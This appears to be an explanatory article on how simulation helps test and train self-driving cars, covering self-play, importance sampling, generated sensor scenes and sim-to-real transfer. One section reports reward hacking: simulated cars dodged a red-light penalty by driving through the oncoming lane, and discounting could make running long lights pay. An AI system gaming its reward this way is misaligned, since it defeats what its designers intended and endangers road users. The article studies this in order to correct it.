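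Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, had less success with the same approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. Their two systems averaged about 25 and 23 on the CARLA tests. This was not an exact replication, because their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and they used at most 630 years of simulated driving, compared with its 9,500. The system with fewer collisions hit other road users about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, but it lost points for wrong turns and for errors at traffic lights and stop signs.

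Practicing in simulation may also matter more than practicing against copies of the same driving system. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car in simulated traffic, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many rounds.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

A simulator that faithfully copies ordinary traffic produces dangerous situations as rarely as real roads do. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, addressed this by training the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car being tested. Most of these vehicles drive as people do in recordings, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Crashes become far more common than on a real road, so each one must be given less weight when estimating the car's real crash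 rate.

The method is called *importance sampling*. If a sequence of events *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) in the test, a crash in that sequence gets the weight

*W* = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all the crashes, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins but never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million trips, so engineers would need about 10 million ordinary trips to observe ten crashes. If they make the cut-in happen on half of all trips, they can expect ten crashes in 2,000 trips. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they weight each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002/2,000, again one per million.

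In Feng and colleagues' simulated highway tests, each 400 metres long, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. The weighted crash rate still agreed with the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. Measuring the rate to within 30 percent took an average of 91,000 tests (about 23,000 miles), instead of 190 million tests (47 million miles).

The researchers also drove a real Lincoln around two test tracks while a computer fed it virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million on each.

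The weights are accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate them are accurate. If sharp cut-ins really happen on one trip in 1,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low. The test must also include every way the car could crash. Suppose mattresses falling from trucks cause two more crashes per million trips, but the simulator leaves them out. The true rate is then three times the estimate, and running more tests won't reveal the error. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or roadworks.

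### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

GIGAFLOW gives the car the location of everything, so it can't show whether the car would recognise a strange object. Engineers need simulated camera and lidar data to test that.

Waymo (2026) describes such a simulator in *The Waymo World Model*. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and adapted it to produce matching camera and lidar data. The simulator can therefore generate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Engineers can change the car's path, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe the scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

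Waymo has not published figures on whether simulating rare hazards makes its cars safer. One simulated scene it published in February 2026 showed a flooded street with floating furniture. In April, one of its cars drove into a real flood in San Antonio. So being able to simulate a hazard doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it correctly.

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much generated video could help a detector find trucks carrying trees. These trucks are so rare that a detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1.0 percent of them. The researchers adapted their video generator to the trucks using half truck clips and half ordinary clips, so that it could still generate normal traffic. Adding 500 generated clips to the detector's training data raised the share of trucks it found to 69.7 percent. Its average precision on ordinary objects barely changed,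 from 66.7 to 66.8 percent.

That is a very large gain from adding 1 percent more data, and it addresses Liu and Feng's concern about rarity. But the detector still missed three trucks in ten, and the experiment tested only whether it could detect one kind of object, not how well a car would drive.

The generator also made mistakes. When Cheng and colleagues specified an object's appearance, an AI judge found that the result matched a reference picture 63 percent of the time and a written description 59 percent of the time. A detector trained on wrongly drawn objects could learn the wrong features.

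Generating video is also slow. On eight graphics chips, M4World produces 2.3 frames per second for six cameras and a lidar. Its training clips run at ten frames per second, and at that rate each second of driving takes more than four seconds to generate. GIGAFLOW's 9,500 years of practice would take about 41,000 years to generate at that speed. Companies can therefore simulate billions of miles with simple shapes, but have to choose which scenes to generate in full detail.

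### Variety does not always fix the weakness

Do and colleagues argue that generating many different dangerous scenes won't by itself fix the weakness behind a failure, because the same crash can have different causes. One car may hit an oncoming vehicle because it recognised the vehicle too late, and another because it steered erratically. A program that only searches for crashes treats the two cases alike. Retraining may then teach the car to pass those particular scenes without correcting the cause.

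Such a program can also find one easy way to cause crashes and keep repeating it, or exploit a flaw in the simulator that has no equivalent on the road.

Do and colleagues' method, SPHINX, diagnoses the failure first. It estimates which parts of the image influenced the car's decision, how certain the decision was and how much the controls fluctuated. It also measures mismatch, the share of the influence that came from irrelevant parts of the image. If only 30 percent came from lanes, vehicles and other relevant objects, the mismatch is 0.7. A vision-language model then suggests a cause, and a language model writes new scenes that target it. For a car that detects a stationary bus but doesn't brake, the new scenes would require it to respond to stationary obstacles.

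The researchers report that several driving systems became more robust when retrained on these scenes than when retrained on scenes generated by other methods, but they tested this in simulation. Another limitation is that the diagnosis comes from AI models, which can give a plausible but wrong explanation.

Waymo's school-bus violations show why simulations need to vary the conditions that cause a failure. Changing the colour of the bus or the weather would not have exposed the fault, which depended on whether the car calculated that it was in the way. If conditions on the road produced a failure once in 2,000 encounters, 10,000 simulated encounters with the same mix of conditions would have had a 99 percent chance of producing at least one. Waymo's tests before the release probably either lacked the conditions that triggered the fault or didn't count the car's behaviour as a failure.

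### Simulated people

Rare situations often depend on what people do, and simulated people are much simpler than real ones. In nuPlan and Waymax, versions of the *Intelligent Driver Model* control the other vehicles. Its formula for acceleration is

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the driver's maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the preferred speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the gap the driver considers safe. At half the preferred speed and twice the safe gap, the driver uses 69 percent of the maximum acceleration. The formula describes car-following fairly well, but it leaves out a driver who is looking at a phone or waving someone across.

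Self-play produces more varied drivers, but they are still copies of the same network. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. For example, all the copies might learn that when two cars meet in a narrow street, the one going downhill reverses. This would work in training, but a human driver wouldn't know the rule. In Sisask and colleagues' tests, the car sometimes pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic. Both drivers braked in time, but neither made way, so the car was stuck.

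*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained cars for up to 100 billion steps and found that this much practice alone did not prepare them for traffic that followed a different model. It recommends varying the drivers' rewards, as GIGAFLOW does.

In GIGAFLOW's simulated test, the car averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Every other road user was a copy of the same network, set to drive cautiously, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes, but they drive among other people. The test shows that these cars can avoid each other, but not that they are safer than people in human traffic.

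Pedestrians are a particular weakness. As *SHRED* (2026) points out, GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same rules as its cars and choose destinations in the same way. But a child running out between parked cars doesn't move like a car. *SHRED* instead trains pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles together, each with its own goals, rewards and way of moving.

Human recordings can make simulated traffic more realistic. *SPACeR* rewards cars for driving like a model trained on human behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human driving to self-play. Lu and colleagues use a similar idea when they combine imitation with reward. But strange behaviour is the hardest to simulate, and the recordings help least with it because they contain few examples.

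### Rewards satisfied in unwanted ways

A car that learns by trial and error may earn its reward without doing what the engineers intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In the Tartu simulator, a car lost points for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations and found this behaviour in about 16 percent of them. Most of the rest occurred because the two simulators used different criteria for when a car that has already crossed the line is breaking the rule.

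The researchers also didn't penalise crossing a stop line, because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. The cars usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 14 percent of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Even a sensible penalty may not keep a simulated car from running a red light if the wait is too long. GIGAFLOW multiplies the value of a reward by 0.999 for each 0.3-second step before the car receives it. A 60-second red light lasts 200 steps, which cuts the value of a destination beyond it by 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A car that loses only 0.1 points for running the light would therefore gain by doing so. A ten-second light would cut the value by only about 3 percent, so the car would stop. For this reason, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to ten seconds or less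 in training, and found that the cars then waited at longer ones too.

Engineers could correct these faults because they noticed them, but they may not notice that a reward is badly chosen for a rare situation until the car encounters that situation on the road.

### Hazards missing from the simulator

Self-play can produce situations that no engineer scripted. In GIGAFLOW, for example, cars learned to merge from several lanes into one and to turn around when an accident blocked the road. But the simulator can only recombine the elements it contains. It represents every fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle, so it cannot represent water too deep to cross or a stop sign that swings out from a school bus.

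A video generator can depict far more, but someone still has to request the right scene. M4World needs either at least a few real clips to learn a rare object from or a picture edited to include it. Even if the object looks right, it may behave wrongly. A simulated elephant copied from videos may not react to an approaching car as a real one would, and Waymo probably has no lidar recordings of real elephants to check it against.

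Simulation therefore helps cars learn to handle known hazards much more than it helps engineers discover unknown ones. In the earlier example of Fleet B, even perfect practice on every hazard the engineers found in 10 million test miles would leave 99 percent of the risk, unless it also taught the cars to handle similar hazards.

### From simulation to the road

Small differences between a simulator and the real world can make a trained system fail. When Sisask and colleagues moved their cars from the training simulator to another simulator, CARLA, the cars made no meaningful progress because they steered too much or too little. The researchers fixed this by randomly changing the effect of the steering and accelerator by up to 10 percent during training, so that the cars learned to cope with differences in handling. They have not yet put the system in a real car.

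Cusumano-Towner and colleagues likewise say that engineers must transfer self-play to real vehicles before anyone can make claims about it in the physical world. Feng and colleagues used a real car, but to measure its crash rate more quickly rather than to reduce it. M4World improved a detector, which should help a car avoid the objects it now detects, but the researchers didn't test this.

Waymo's safety record is the best evidence that simulation is compatible with very safe driving. The company says its software has driven billions of simulated miles, but it has published no comparison that isolates the effect of simulation.

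Crash counts would be a slow way to make that comparison. Based on Understanding AI's review, better driving software could probably prevent fewer than one in five of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Even if simulated practice prevented all the preventable ones and Waymo gave the improved software to half its fleet, detecting the difference in injury crashes would take about a billion miles, or five years at the current rate of driving.

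Counting specific mistakes would give an answer much sooner. If cars illegally pass stopped school buses once in every 2,000 encounters, about 6,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that new software does better. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take two weeks, as long as someone checked every one.
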